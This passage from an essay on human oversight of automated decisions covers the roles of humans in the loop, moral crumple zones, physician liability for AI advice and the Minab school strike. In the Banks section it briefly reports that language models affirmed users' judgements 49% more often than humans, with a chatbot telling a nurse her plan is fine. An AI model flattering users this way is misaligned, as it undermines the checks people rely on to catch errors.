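| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risks of automation |
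| Friction | To slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | To keep a human job |
| Interface | To help users deal with the system |

Premises 1 to 4 mainly concern the corrective role, and premise 5 concerns the justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop serve only as stand-ins.

One person may have conflicting roles. A nurse who wants to correct as many errors as possible should focus on the doubtful cases, but then most patients get no human decision. A person can also make a decision look more legitimate without improving it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, so an agency might gain public acceptance by adding a reviewer who changes nothing.

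They recommend that lawmakers state the human's intended role and regulate people and software as one system, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors. A hospital that wants its nurse to correct errors would then have to count errors, and one that wants the nurse to give patients reasons would have to check that the nurse can do so.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable. If an agency trusts an algorithm only if staff override it often, Green thinks the agency should improve the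 algorithm or stop using it.

In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the scores if they never change a sentence, since they can't improve sentencing that way. This is a good objection to the court's reason for upholding the sentence, but it is weaker against the general rule, because a score could change the sentence in some borderline cases without determining it by itself.

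Even perfect oversight would not make every tool acceptable. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, object to the surveillance, which might become worse if the software were more accurate. A reviewer who corrected every false match would make such a system harder to oppose.

Green would instead require agencies to justify a tool before they use it. An agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm is suitable. The agency would have to respect "red lines" against some uses, and consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people alone should decide. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add an algorithm only if research shows that it improves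 their decisions.

The agency would also have to show experimentally that its proposed form of oversight works, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the tool. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

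Under this scheme, the benefits agency would have had to test its reviewers before introducing the software. A trial on a few hundred old claims with known answers would probably have shown that reviewers with two minutes and no record couldn't tell wrong flags from correct ones.

The main drawback of requiring evidence that reviewers can do the job is delay, which does harm if the existing practice is worse than the one that would replace it, as it may have been in Allegheny County. Green replies that an agency can reform its practice without an algorithm, but other reforms take time too. Experiments with simulated cases can also mislead, and a private hospital has no city council to approve its report. Still, the requirement seems modest, since the whole safeguard depends on the reviewers.

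### Colleagues, developers and the people affected

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people, including colleagues, developers and those affected by the decisions. Software that sounds certain may discourage professionals from asking a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. A nurse who would once have asked a sceptical colleague about a patient's care plan may instead ask a chatbot and be told that the plan is fine.

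Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional and neglects the person subject to the decision. Ji would also ask whether that person can understand, question and reshape the decision. Asking this has practical as well as moral value, because the person affected may be the first to see a mistake. For example, a claimant can often tell at once that the agency has counted the same wages twice, which no reviewer could see from a short summary.

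Involving claimants can easily make them responsible for the agency's errors. MIDAS sent automated questionnaires to the people it accused, often to mailboxes that nobody was monitoring, and began taking money if they did not answer. Green similarly criticizes the right to ask for human review after a decision, since many people lack the means or knowledge to use it and the harm may already have happened. Agencies would do better to show claimants the evidence early and not treat silence as an admission.

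Banks and Ji argue for these changes but report no trials of them, so it is unclear how many errors the changes would prevent. Involving more people can also leave no one clearly responsible, so an organisation still has to name who decides what.

Some legal proposals would move liability, as well as oversight, away from the single reviewer. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, such as the organisations that create AI products. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures are often outside the reviewer's control and that the law should avoid unproductive "scapegoating".

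### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes most of the blame when it fails. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". News coverage and the design of the system can produce this effect without anyone planning it.

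Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

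Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error. A presidential commission later found systemic problems but still wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Yet the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, and they misjudged it because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known about clogging at the plant for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

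Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that their share of the blame exceeded their share of control. This is hard to prove because there is no agreed way to measure either share. Crootof and colleagues offer a usable test, under which it may be legitimate to hold a person responsible if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

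The captain of the American destroyer USS John McCain seems to fail this test. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and neither helmsman noticed that the wrong station was steering because the display showed this in very small type. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

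Responsibility is less clear-cut in a Detroit case where police arrested a Black man solely because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Unlike the captain, the detective could have looked for other evidence, and Green agrees that the investigation should have been more thorough. But the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose the tool had far more control than the detective over how many wrong matches reached detectives, and disciplining the detective did not reduce that number.

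### The physician as the last check

In April 2024 the federation of American state medical boards, which license and discipline physicians, published a policy under which "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any resulting harm. The policy also acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation (Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*).

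Physicians usually have the power to reject an AI system's advice, but they may lack the information and time to judge it. Ashoo cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information generated by GPT-4o. Thirteen percent of the clinicians noticed none, and they did not detect more when more was at stake. The encounters were simulated, the clinicians were inexperienced and the model is now old, so experienced doctors with current systems may do better or worse.

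Ashoo divides verification into three steps. The physician checks that the sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, then that the AI interpreted them correctly, and finally that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. Finding a quotation is quick, but judging the conclusion may require redoing most of the reasoning. A clinician with about 11 minutes per visit, as at Penda's clinics, can't do this often.

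There is a good case for making one physician answer to the patient, who needs somebody to explain the treatment. A physician who expects to explain it also has a reason to check it. But the physician can answer for a decision without bearing all the blame for it, and may not have chosen the software, set its alarm threshold or decided how many patients to see in a shift. A policy that holds the physician responsible for "any harms" makes the physician a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors that hardly any physician would have caught in the time available.

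A fairer policy would hold physicians responsible for errors they could reasonably have caught, hospitals for choosing and monitoring the software and giving physicians enough time to check its output, and suppliers for defects and misleading accuracy claims. These boundaries would often be disputed, but hospitals would have a reason to find out whether their physicians can catch the errors before making them responsible for catching them.

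### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported at least 175 deaths. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, so the public account depends on press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials.

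The reports broadly agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school was on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had for years shown separate entrances, dividing walls and a playground. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays American media reports that intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database.

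The reports differ on the part that AI played. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (March 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, who blamed the people who compile target lists. In this account, the compound had probably been on such a list for years, and AI might have caught the error by comparing old and new images. Later reports citing US officials list over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence, and O'Connor's summary also includes ignored warnings. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only AI, which goes further than the article's own summary, where reduced staffing for preventing civilian harm is also listed.

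According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. That report could be true even if a human made the original mistake, because software that draws on a database will repeat the database's errors.

Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. But 凤凰网 reports that some staff at US Central Command, which directed the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

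David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though this is not a finding of the inquiry. Even if he is right, the published accounts don't establish what that person saw, how long they had, or whether any warning reached them. If they saw only a record of a military compound and had no time to look further, they were much like the benefits reviewer without the claimant's file, and blaming them alone would make them a moral crumple zone. If they saw a warning and had time to investigate, they bear much more responsibility. In either case, the inquiry would also have to consider who set the pace of the strikes and who left the databases unconnected.

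Blaming the AI could equally protect the people who made those choices, and software can't answer to the families. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. A person may well have approved the target, but the families can't learn who it was or why they did it while the findings remain secret.
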